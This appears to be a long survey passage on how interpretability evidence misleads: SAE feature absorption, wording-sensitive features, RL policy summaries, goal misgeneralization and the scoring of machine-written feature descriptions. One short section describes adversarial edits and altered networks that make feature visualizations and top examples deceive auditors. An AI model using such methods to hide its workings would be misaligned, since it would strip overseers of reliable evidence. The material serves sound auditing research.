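A feature can be stable and have top-activating examples that look accurate, yet fail to fire on some of the cases it appears to cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seems to detect words beginning with S. It stays at zero on "short", although the model can spell the word. A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

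Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*, and it results from the penalty on activations in SAE training. Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is the direction for the word "short". If we ignore its other properties, an ordinary S-word such as "sun" gives the activation vector s. The word "short" gives s + t, because it also starts with S.

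The natural solution has one feature for each direction, so w₁ = u₁ = s and w₂ = u₂ = t, where w denotes encoder vectors and u denotes decoder directions. On "short", both features have an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2.

The SAE can do better by changing two of the vectors:

- w₁ = s − t and u₁ = s
- w₂ = t and u₂ = t + s

On "sun", the first feature's activation is (s − t) · s = 1, and the reconstruction is s, as before. On "short", the first feature's activation is (s − t) · (s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0. The second feature has activation 1 and adds back t + s, the full vector. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty on "short" has dropped from 2 to 1.

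In a small simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the general property occurred in 25 percent of inputs and the specific one in 5 percent, always together with the general one. Separate features would have an average penalty of 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30, while absorption reduces it to 0.25. Their SAE learned the absorbed solution. When the two properties occurred independently, it learned one clean feature for each.

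The real SAE for Gemma shows the same pattern. The "short" feature's decoder direction contains a small "starts with S" component, about a fifth as large as the one in the main "starts with S" feature. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount of that component. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set this feature to zero, the model's preference for the correct answer fell sharply. When they first removed only the S component from the feature, setting it to zero had little effect.

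A list of top examples doesn't reveal this, because "short" is missing from the S feature's list along with thousands of other S-words that just scored lower. Trying a few more words may not help either. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, describes absorption using the example of a feature that fires on 95 percent of S-words and fails on an arbitrary 5 percent. If someone tried ten random S-words, the feature would fire on all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

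The gap can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues ran a simulation in which the strength of the general property varied. The feature for that property had an activation of 1.00 when the property occurred alone, 0.22 when both properties were present at full strength, and zero when both were present but the general one was somewhat weaker. Partly absorbed cases would therefore rank too low to appear in a top-ten list.

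Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those that allowed fewer features to be active at once. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly activates in its place. *SAEBench* extends the count to partial absorption and to cases that involve several features.

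Nearly all this evidence comes from first letters, which are convenient to study because the correct answer is always known. It is harder to measure how often absorption affects features for less clear-cut concepts, such as deception. But the argument about the penalty applies to any property that always comes with a more general one, so there is no obvious reason to expect those features to be exempt.

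More training data doesn't seem to solve absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found no systematic reduction with more data, and SAEs trained on fewer tokens often did better than the 500-million-token reference. Chanin and colleagues suggest training methods that account for hierarchies. They also suggest looking for features whose encoder and decoder vectors disagree, as w₁ and u₁ do above, although such a mismatch can have other causes.

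### Readings that change with the wording

Besides the consistent gaps that absorption leaves, small changes of wording can alter which features are active, even when the meaning hardly changes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had a language model produce 50 versions of each input, each with one word replaced by a synonym, and checked how many of the most active features were still among the most active. In five SAEs for Gemma and Llama models, the overlap was 66 to 73 percent, so a single synonym displaced about 30 percent of the most active features.

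The features that someone would be most likely to look at were much more stable. Li and colleagues also followed the five features with the highest activations in each input, and no synonym switched any of them on or off, so the turnover was among weaker features. The inputs were short, mostly 5 to 30 tokens, so one word was a substantial part of each.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that weak features are especially unstable in SAEs that keep a fixed number of features and set the rest to zero. Suppose an SAE keeps three, and the four highest scores are 9.0, 7.0, 4.1 and 4.0. If replacing a word with a synonym lowers the third score to 3.9, that feature drops to zero and the fourth takes its place, although neither score has changed much. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), altering a prompt's context or wrapping the prompt in other text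 changed the active features more than either of two local edits did.

Top-activating examples are passages on which the feature is far above the cutoff, so they don't show whether a passage on which it only just fires would still activate it if paraphrased. This is mainly a problem when someone relies on the feature to detect what its description names.

### Deliberate manipulation

Someone can also cause these failures deliberately. Li and colleagues searched for the single-token changes that most disturbed SAE feature activations. These changes could switch off even features with clear descriptions, while simple classifiers still recognized the topic from the model's own activations.

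A developer can also alter the network and leave the inputs alone. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues built image networks whose optimized images show patterns unrelated to how the networks process ordinary images. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023), Nanfack and colleagues changed networks so that their units seemed to respond to something else, while barely changing how the networks classified images. An auditor who receives a network from a developer with something to hide therefore can't treat optimized images or top-activating examples as independent evidence.

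## How selected episodes mislead about agents

Clips of an agent can mislead viewers even though they show what the agent really did. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) used eleven kinds of summary to show people the same three agents. With some kinds, viewers compared the agents almost perfectly on one question and very badly on another.

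### Three Frogger agents with known faults

Amitai and Amir also used Frogger. After crossing the road, the frog has to jump between logs on the river to reach lilypads at the top of the screen. The player completes a level by getting two frogs onto lilypads, after which the cars and logs speed up. The player has three lives and loses one if a car hits the frog, if the frog falls into the river or drifts off the screen on a log, or if the level takes too many moves.

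Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents:

- The *optimized* agent sees cars at a moderate distance, which they tuned until it played well.
- The *high-vision* agent sees cars from two to three times as far away, which makes it overcautious on the road.
- The *fear-water* agent sees as far as the optimized one, but its training penalized a death in the river by 10,000 points instead of 200. Reaching a lilypad earned only 5,000.

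They then ran each agent through 2,000 test games:

| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level reached | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lives lost in the river | 2,395 | 411 | 0 |
| Lives lost to cars | 1,051 | 888 | 3,604 |
| Lives lost by running out of moves | 14 | 3,027 | 2,396 |
| Lives lost per game | 1.73 | 2.16 | 3.00 |

The fear-water agent could cross the road but did not jump onto the logs, so it never completed a level.

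Sequeira and Gervasio selected clips by scoring states in three ways. The first two were how often the agent had visited the state and how consistently it chose the same action there. The third used V(s), the agent's expected future reward from the state. A state is *favorable* if no state that can follow it has a higher value, and *adverse* if none has a lower value.

Six kinds of summary showed four clips from one end of one of these scales, such as the most frequent states or the least frequent. Three kinds showed two clips from each end. One kind showed six clips, one of each type. The last kind was a single longer clip that followed the agent from an adverse state to a favorable one along a likely path. The short clips lasted 21 time steps, or about five seconds. The long clip lasted at most 80 steps, no longer than four short ones.

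Sequeira and Gervasio excluded five of the 82 participants, leaving 77, because they had answered at most two of five quiz questions about the game correctly or had finished the survey in under six minutes. Each participant saw six of the eleven kinds of summary, always with the three agents side by side. The instructions called the agents "players" and said they were different people each time, so participants would not carry over what they had learned.

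After each set of videos, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each player could reach advanced levels and that each player needed help. They also marked the parts of the screen where each player spent its time and where it needed practice.

### Measuring a wrong comparison

Sequeira and Gervasio took the average ratings of the three agents and turned them into shares that add up to 1. Each share is proportional to e raised to the rating, so the highest rating gets most of the total. They did the same with the agents' actual results, using the level reached for the first question and lives lost per game for the second. If p is the list of shares from the ratings, q the list from the results and m the average of the two, the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is

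½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

A value of 0 means viewers compared the agents correctly, and a value near 1 means they got the comparison badly wrong. Rating every agent one point too high leaves the shares unchanged, so the value depends only on the differences between agents.

Some of the viewers' mistakes increase the divergence much more than others. Average levels of 4.6, 2.0 and 1.0 give shares of about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Swapping the best two agents would give a divergence of about 0.62, while swapping the worst two would give less than 0.03. These values are only illustrative, because the study may have rescaled its numbers first. The question about levels therefore mostly tests whether viewers can pick out the best agent, and the question about help mostly tests whether they can pick out the one that loses the most lives.

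These are the divergences for each kind of summary:

| Clips shown | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable states | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Adverse states | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Consistent choices | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Inconsistent choices | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Favorable and adverse | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Consistent and inconsistent | 0.23 | 0.06 |
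| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each type | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One long clip | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Showing frequent states led to a perfect comparison of the levels the agents could reach, but a poor comparison of which agents needed help. Showing infrequent states had the opposite effect. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the error with frequent states to the high-vision and fear-water agents, and the error with infrequent states to the optimized and high-vision agents.

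This may be because the optimized agent's frequent states included some on the river, while the other two agents' frequent states were on the road or the grass beside it. Viewers could therefore recognize the best agent but had little to help them judge which of the others was worse. The high-vision agent's rarest states were on a log near the left edge of the river. Clips of those states would show it well on its way to the lilypads, but not how much time it wasted on the road.

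Combining two frequent and two infrequent states reduced both divergences to 0.06. But variety did not always help. The summary with one clip of each type had a larger budget than any of the four-clip summaries but did worse than most of them. Sequeira and Gervasio think so many different moments confused viewers, and that the clips of rare situations and inconsistent choices made the agents look worse than they were. The single long clip did well on both questions, perhaps because it showed how the agent normally gets out of difficulty.

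Each of these figures depends on a few clips and the answers of 36 to 50 people, and the study gives no margin of error. Four other infrequent states might have misled viewers less. The results show that a selection rule can do well on one question and badly on another, but they are too limited to rank the eleven kinds of summary.

### The agent that avoided water

Viewers had particular trouble with the fear-water agent. They thought it needed equal practice in all parts of the game, although its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs. The divergence on the practice question was between 0.44 and 0.80 with every kind of summary. Sequeira and Gervasio explain that the agent's behavior was too limited for any selection rule to find clearly different moments to show.

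Part of that divergence may come from the answer key, which used the number of deaths in each region to decide where an agent needed practice. The fear-water agent never died in the river because it never went in, so a viewer who correctly said it needed practice there would have disagreed with the key. An agent that avoids a task never fails at it, so the same problem could occur in any evaluation that counts failures.

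Another of the study's measures directly compares viewers' ratings of each agent with the agent's results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between them for the fear-water agent was 0.98 or 0.99 with every kind of summary. These distances reveal little about how well viewers judged the agent, because the measure compares the spread of the ratings with the spread of the results, and this agent's results had no spread. It reached level 1 and lost three lives in every game, so any realistic set of ratings would have been far from its results.

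*IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023), a later toolkit for neural-network agents, goes beyond highlight clips by scoring every time step of every recorded game on several measures, then grouping whole games with similar scores. This keeps ordinary stretches of play in the analysis, but Sequeira and Gervasio did not test whether the groups help people judge an agent.

### Confidence is a poor warning

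If viewers felt less sure when a summary misled them, they could ask for more evidence. In the Frogger study, participants rated their confidence after each set of videos, and the kind of summary had no significant effect (p = 0.047, where the study's other tests required p < 0.01). The largest difference was between the long clip, after which participants were most confident, and the summary with one clip of each type, after which they were least confident. This matches how well the two worked. But participants gave a single rating for all the questions, so it could not show that frequent states were a good guide to one question and a bad guide to another.

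The HIGHLIGHTS study found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy in both of its experiments. In the second, participants chose the better Pac-Man agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Conversely, when Amir and Amir asked people to compare the weakest agent with the strongest, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made them more confident than HIGHLIGHTS did but not significantly more accurate.

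In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating power pellets and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behavior in one state. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

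| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting from a similar state during training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image marking what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

None of these is a policy summary, though the video comes close. Only with the video were people more accurate when they felt more confident, and with descriptions of the next action they were less accurate. People were often overconfident, and neither how easy they found the task nor how well they thought they understood an explanation predicted their performance.

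This matters because many evaluations rely on such ratings. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that studies commonly ask participants whether they understand or prefer an explanation, and argues that researchers should measure what people can do with it. A developer who asked viewers only whether the clips were helpful could choose a summary that left them confident in wrong beliefs about the agent.

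### Scores that share the agent's mistakes

Many selection rules rely on the agent's own estimates, so they can miss states the agent has misjudged. Suppose a Pac-Man agent hasn't learned that a corridor is a dead end. At the entrance, its Q-values are 505 for going in and 500 for going past, so it goes in. The correct values would be 50 and 500. The importance of this state should therefore be 450, but it is only 5 by the agent's estimates, so HIGHLIGHTS would almost certainly leave it out.

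A summary of an agent's favorable states can include situations that look bad to a person. The fear-water agent, for example, gave its highest value estimate to a state that looks like a trap to a person, with water ahead, a car behind and the edge of the screen to the agent's left.

Sequeira and Gervasio have a check for this but did not include it in the user study. A designer lists the states that should count as goals, which in Frogger are those with a lilypad directly ahead, and the software flags any favorable states that are not on the list. It flagged none for the optimized and high-vision agents, but it flagged all three of the fear-water agent's favorable states. The check works because the list comes from outside the agent, so it depends on how well the designer knows the task.

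Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. This would help if the agents make different mistakes, but agents with the same training may make the same ones.

Another option is to measure importance by experiment. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the *true criticality* of a moment as the average reward the agent loses if it acts at random for the next n steps and then returns to its policy. Anyone with a simulator can estimate this by running the game many times with and without the random actions. In the paper's comparisons, the relationship between true criticality and a score computed from the agent's own outputs was often noisy.

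This measure also has a weakness, because it depends on how well the agent acts. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that in a dangerous situation, a bad policy can have low true criticality even though the agent's own score is high. If the agent is about to crash anyway, acting at random makes its outcome little worse. At the dead end, random moves would avoid the corridor some of the time and could do better than the policy, so the true criticality could be negative. Someone looking for faults should therefore examine states with very low values as well as very high ones.

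### Policies that agree in every clip

Even with a perfect score, the recordings may not contain the states that matter. Consider two policies for a game in which the agent has to collect a coin:

- Policy A: always move toward the coin.
- Policy B: always move toward the end of the level.

If the coin is at the end of every level, the two policies behave identically, and no selection of clips from those levels can show which one the agent has learned. Amitai and Amir's disagreement summaries, which are built from states where two agents act differently, would be empty.

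*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) describes an agent trained on the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls such behavior *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Another example is an agent on a simple grid that goes to where the goal was during training after someone has moved the goal.

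*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides levels by whether the intended goal can be distinguished from a substitute. Nearly all of its trained agents did well on levels where the goals can't be distinguished, but some pursued the substitute on levels where the goals can be. A highlight reel drawn only from levels where the goals can't be distinguished would make those agents look faultless.

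A summary shows only a small part of the policy, so for most agents it leaves a viewer with some gaps of this kind. The optimized Frogger agent encountered 348 distinct states, counting those that look identical to its limited vision as one. Four clips of 21 steps can show at most 84 of these, or 24 percent, so a viewer has to guess what the agent does in the rest. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that participants in their study filled the gaps with their own ideas of how a normal person plays Frogger.

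### Showing behavior from unfamiliar states

One remedy is to take the agent somewhere new and record what it does. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, do this in four steps:

1. The agent acts in its training environment, and the method pauses it at a random moment.
2. A second policy, designed to explore, takes control for a fixed number of steps and moves the agent to a less familiar state.
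3. The original policy takes over again and continues to the end.
4. The viewer watches what the agent does from the unfamiliar state.

REACT, described earlier, also looks for revealing starting points, but it places the agent there directly. Frost and colleagues make the agent travel to the new state so that the clips show only states it could reach.

The method was tested on a grid of four connected rooms. During training, the agent always started in the same room. It usually reached its goal from there, but it usually failed when it started in the room used for the test. Participants watched ten videos that started from random, critical or unfamiliar states. Only the videos from unfamiliar states showed the agent in the test room.

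In the first task, participants saw the agent in the test room and had to choose its actual behavior from three continuations. One of the wrong answers always showed an agent succeeding, and the other showed a different kind of failure. In the second task, other participants predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from a given state.

| Videos shown | Chose the right continuation | Predicted success or failure |
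|---|---|---|
| Random states | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Unfamiliar states | 36% | 69% |

Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time in the first task. People who had seen random or critical states did far worse, so the videos had misled them. They had repeatedly watched the agent succeed, and many probably chose the continuation in which it succeeded. Frost and colleagues noticed that some participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

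Videos from unfamiliar states led to significantly higher accuracy than the other two kinds, but only to about the level of guessing. They seem to have removed a false belief without teaching people how the agent behaves. With only ten participants per group, the percentages are also imprecise.

The second task showed no significant difference between the groups, which had 17 to 21 people each. It used two agents, each of which succeeded from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always predicted failure would have been right about 75 percent of the time, more often than any group was.

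The setting also favored the method, because the grid was simple enough for Frost and colleagues to program an ideal exploring policy. A larger environment would require training one. The method is unlikely to help with states that the agent can't reach in its training environment. In CoinRun, for example, an exploring policy could move the agent all over the level, but it couldn't move the coin. To reveal that fault, someone has to suspect that the coin's position matters and build levels with the coin in a different place.

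### Causes shared with top-activating examples

Most of these problems have a counterpart in the study of neurons and SAE features:

| Cause | Clips of an agent | Top examples for a neuron or feature |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow pool | The coin is at the end of every training level, so no clip can separate the two goals | BERT's neuron 221 seems to detect questions about songs if the examples all come from Quora |
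| Selection of extremes | Infrequent states make viewers confuse the optimized and high-vision Frogger agents | The strongest activations can hide a weaker kind of input that is far more common |
| A score supplied by the thing being explained | Wrong Q-values keep the states an agent misjudges out of the summary | The unit's activation selects the inputs, so even a random direction has a list that looks meaningful |
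| A reader who fills the gaps | Viewers who saw an agent succeed from one room expect it to succeed from another | Annotators find patterns in some sets of sentences picked at random |

A top-activating example can mislead readers even about the input it shows, because they see a passage and its activation but not what in the passage caused the activation. A clip, by contrast, accurately shows what the agent did in a particular state, such as moving the frog left when it was on the grass. If the policy chooses at random between several actions, the clip shows only one of them, but the agent did take that action. Viewers go wrong when they generalize from the clip to other states.

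Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show how this can happen. They looked for SAE features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and took the 100 with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The passages on which such a feature fires contain both reasoning and words characteristic of it, such as "wait" and "but". A person who read them might well conclude that the feature detects reasoning, even if it responds to the words.

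Ma and colleagues found the words that most strongly activated each feature and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, this activated between 45 and 90 percent of the features. Since the words alone can activate a feature, they are a likely cause of its activation in the original passages too.

For features that did not respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the passages that had activated them most strongly, keeping the reasoning but changing the wording. They found paraphrases that no longer activated the features. This is more direct evidence about the original passages, because if a paraphrase keeps the reasoning but does not activate the feature, the reasoning alone was not enough to activate it.

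They suggest that SAE training encourages such features. A word like "wait" produces much the same pattern in the network each time, while reasoning takes many forms. The SAE incurs a smaller penalty on its activations by representing the one stable pattern than by representing all the variations. Their argument relies on a simplified mathematical model. Their tests are also strict, since a feature that responds partly to wording could still carry some information about reasoning.

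Clips can also leave causes unclear, as with the robot gripper that closed short of a bowl, but a policy summary can correctly show what an agent did without explaining why. A feature description is a claim about what makes the feature fire, so if the reader mistakes the cause, the description is wrong even for the examples it came from.

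## Writing a description from examples and testing it

Unlike the list of examples it is written from, a description can be wrong. "Fires on text about food" is a claim about what a feature will do on any passage, so anyone can check it against passages that weren't on the list. A description of an agent, such as "the agent turns right when it meets a wall", can be checked the same way. Language models now write many of these descriptions, and other language models usually check them.

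### How a language model describes a feature

The method began with single neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much older language model, and had it write a short description of the pattern. They published descriptions for about 300,000 neurons. OpenAI reported in its announcement that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

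Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to SAE features. Their prompt marks the activating tokens in each snippet and lists their activations below it. The model has to summarize the pattern concisely. It may ignore uninformative examples, and it must not list several interpretations. These instructions produce readable descriptions, but they may also lead the model to describe only one pattern when a feature responds to two.

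Other details of the prompt mattered little. Leaving out the activation values lowered the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.75, and asking the model to reason step by step did not raise it. Descriptions written by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a commercial model) and a person all scored about the same. Paulo and colleagues estimated that describing a million features would cost $200.

### Scoring a description by what it predicts

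Bills and colleagues scored descriptions by simulation, which correlates predicted activations with actual ones. Suppose five tokens have activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6. A prediction of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 misses one of the two active tokens and has a correlation of 0.75. A prediction of 0, 0, 5, 0 and 5 identifies both active tokens and has a correlation of 0.98, although both nonzero values are wrong. For a feature that rarely fires, most of the score depends on predicting when it fires, not how strongly.

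Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier of texts, which also makes it cheaper to test. At 2024 prices, using Llama 70B to score 100,000 features on 100 texts each cost at least $3,600 by simulation but about $590 by detection, in which a model judges whether the feature fires on a text. The embedding test cost about $50. Earlier researchers had tested each description on very few passages because of the high cost.

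Another of their tests, *surprisal*, uses the fact that a relevant description should make a text easier to predict. For a text x and description z, it computes

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where p is the probability a language model gives to the text and z₀ is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". If the description is good, this difference should be larger for texts on which the feature fires than for other texts.

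The tests often rank descriptions differently. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection, 0.28 for embedding and 0.15 for surprisal. One feature responds to words like "is" in certain formal sentences, and its description mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information. The description scored 0.9 in fuzzing, where the judge only had to recognize the right words, but 0.43 in detection, because such verbs occur in all sorts of sentences.

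Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fit the texts that activated the features. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The correlation was 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test.

### The same description can score 100 or 52 percent

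The choice of test texts can matter even more than the choice of test. For the earlier feature that fires on kinds A and B, a language model given only the top examples writes the description "A", which is true of 4.8 percent of the feature's firings.

To score this description, a judge reads 100 snippets, half of which activate the feature, and says which ones fit. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of activating snippets the judge accepts and the share of inactive snippets it rejects. We assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes and that none of the inactive snippets is an A.

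| Activating snippets | Accepted | Inactive snippets rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 with the highest activations | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| 50 drawn at random from all firings | 2.4 of 50 on average | 50 of 50 | 52% |

A score of 52 percent is barely better than guessing. Both rows use the same description and feature, so a published score means little unless the reader knows where the activating snippets came from.

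The two scores stay far apart without the first assumption. If the judge is wrong about one snippet in ten, they are 90 and 52 percent. Dropping the second assumption lowers both scores. If ten of the 50 inactive snippets are A, even a perfect judge wrongly accepts them, and the scores are 90 and 42 percent.

The description "A" is too narrow, but a description can also be too broad, and drawing examples from all of a feature's firings won't reveal that. Suppose a feature fires only on years, its description is "numbers", and five of 50 random inactive snippets contain some other number. The judge accepts all 50 activating snippets and rejects 45 of the inactive ones, so the description scores 95 percent. If every inactive snippet instead contains a price, a score or a phone number, the judge accepts them all, and the description's score falls to 50 percent.

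Even a properly run balanced test can make a description look better than it is, because features are inactive on nearly all text. Suppose a judge using a description accepts 90 percent of activating snippets and rejects 95 percent of inactive ones, for a score of 92.5 percent. If the feature fires on one snippet in a thousand, then 100,000 ordinary snippets include 100 that activate it. The judge accepts 90 of those, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 inactive snippets. Fewer than 2 percent of the snippets the judge accepts therefore activate the feature.

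### An audit of highly rated neuron descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether the highest-scoring descriptions by Bills and colleagues were as accurate as their scores suggested. They picked 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 descriptions with a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6 percent.

Those scores came from ten passages per neuron, of which five contained its top activations and five were random. Huang and colleagues show why this can hide a large error. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description says "2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if a test passage contains "2001". If one random passage in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five will is

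1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

or half a percent. Otherwise, the description can get a perfect score even though the neuron ignores half of what it names.

To look for both kinds of error, they built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For one set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. For the other, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the description. In their own manual check, more than 95 percent of the sentences were valid.

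On average, the neurons fired on 64 percent of the text that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions fit 50 percent of the text on which the neurons fired. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, described as responding to color words, did not fire on "magenta" but fired on a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

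These two percentages are easy to confuse because researchers name them in opposite ways. If we treat a neuron or feature as a detector of what its description names, *precision* is the share of its firings on which the description is true, here 0.50, and *recall* is the share of cases fitting the description on which it fires, here 0.64. Huang and colleagues treat the description as a predictor of when the neuron fires, so they report a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

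Descriptions paired with random neurons had essentially no correct matches, so the original descriptions contained information about their neurons. But descriptions with higher simulation scores were not more accurate in the new test (correlation −0.1). All 300 descriptions had scores between 0.8 and 1, and the lack of a positive correlation is less surprising over such a narrow range.

Some errors may come from vague wording. More than 30 percent of all descriptions by Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether this includes lasagna. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, but two researchers with different ideas about what counts as related could still give the same description different scores.

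Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". A researcher can record the activations of some neurons while the model processes the same sentence with "2000", then insert those values while it processes the sentence with "2023". If those neurons encode the year, the model should output "2001".

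They used this kind of swap on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. For each task, they chose one set of neurons by how highly the relevant descriptions scored, another by how well the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words, and a third at random. Neurons chosen by their descriptions generally had no more effect than random ones, with a partial exception for numbers. Neurons chosen by their activations had a much larger effect, so the tasks could show an effect when there was one.

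Swapping a single neuron never changed the model's answer in the expected way. This may be due to the neurons more than the descriptions, because a network can spread a quantity such as a year over hundreds of neurons. SAE features are meant to avoid that problem, so their causal effects may not be as low. The criticism of the ten-passage score still applies to SAE features, since it depends only on how the researchers chose the passages.

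### How much of a score comes from the feature

Two research groups may report different average scores for their SAEs because one SAE is better or because the groups tested them differently. Van der Ben and colleagues compared these sources of variation. They changed the corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. They also compared three SAE designs with everything else held constant.

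The testing choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE design did, for both language models and all four tests. In simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation and the SAE design for less than 7 percent. The design mattered most in detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 11 percent, compared with 50 percent for the corpus.

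The tests also differed on which design was better. The largest difference between two designs on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, measured by simulation. The same two designs differed by only 0.01 in fuzzing. A researcher who reported only one of these tests could conclude that the design matters or that it makes no difference, depending on the test.

Fuzzing scores were sensitive to how the descriptions were worded. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, the intraclass correlation for fuzzing was 0.24 on Pythia and 0.27 on Apertus, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 for detection. This seems to conflict with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing agrees best with human ratings. Both results could be correct, because the studies used different models and scored the test differently, but fuzzing alone is a weak basis for choosing individual features.

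Part of the problem is that small tests give imprecise scores. If a judge would be right about 75 percent of all texts, its score on 20 texts would typically be off by about ten percentage points, and its score on 200 texts by about three. A ten-point error could move a feature far up or down a ranking by detection score. Van der Ben and colleagues had far fewer activating texts per feature than Paulo and colleagues did.

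Scores with the same name may be on different scales. Paulo and colleagues report detection as the share of correct judgments, while Van der Ben and colleagues report the probability that the judge rates a random activating text above a random inactive one. If half the texts are activating, a judge who rates every text above the cutoff, but every activating text above every inactive one, would score 50 percent on the first measure and 100 percent on the second.

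Averages from two papers are comparable only if the papers used the same corpus, sampling rule, models and scoring formula. Even then, similar averages don't mean the same features scored well. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with several random draws before reaching conclusions. They consider scores unreliable if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the top-ranked features from two draws overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance.

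The paper's results come from one layer in each of two models, with at most 267 features per condition and a single scoring model. The paper does not claim that testing choices matter more than SAE design in every setting.

### Turning an agent's behavior into text

A language model can also describe an agent. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, start by recording the agent, as HIGHLIGHTS does, but they don't select clips. Their method has three steps:

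1. The agent plays 50 episodes, and a program translates every observation and action into words, such as "move forward" or "turn left".
2. GPT-4 Turbo reads the whole record, with the reward so far at each step, and writes ten summaries of the agent's behavior.
3. The method turns the summaries into vectors, ranks them by their distance from the average, and keeps the fifth closest. Summaries nearer the average tend to be too general, and those farther away too specific.

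They tried it on seven agents in small grid worlds. Three of the agents had to pick up a key and unlock a door. One of these saw everything in front of it, one saw only a 3-by-3 square area, and one acted at random. The summary of the short-sighted agent described it as following the wall on its right and reacting only to nearby objects. The summary of the random agent described it as acting without structure and often picking up and dropping keys for no purpose. The random agent is a useful check because a language model could easily have invented a strategy for it.

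Six graduate students in reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries of every agent except the random one. With partial matches counted as half, SySLLM covered 81 percent of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82 percent of the points in SySLLM's summaries. None of them agreed with the statement that one agent often checks for walls around it. The overall agreement is reassuring, but in two minutes of video the students could have missed the same rare behavior that the summary left out.

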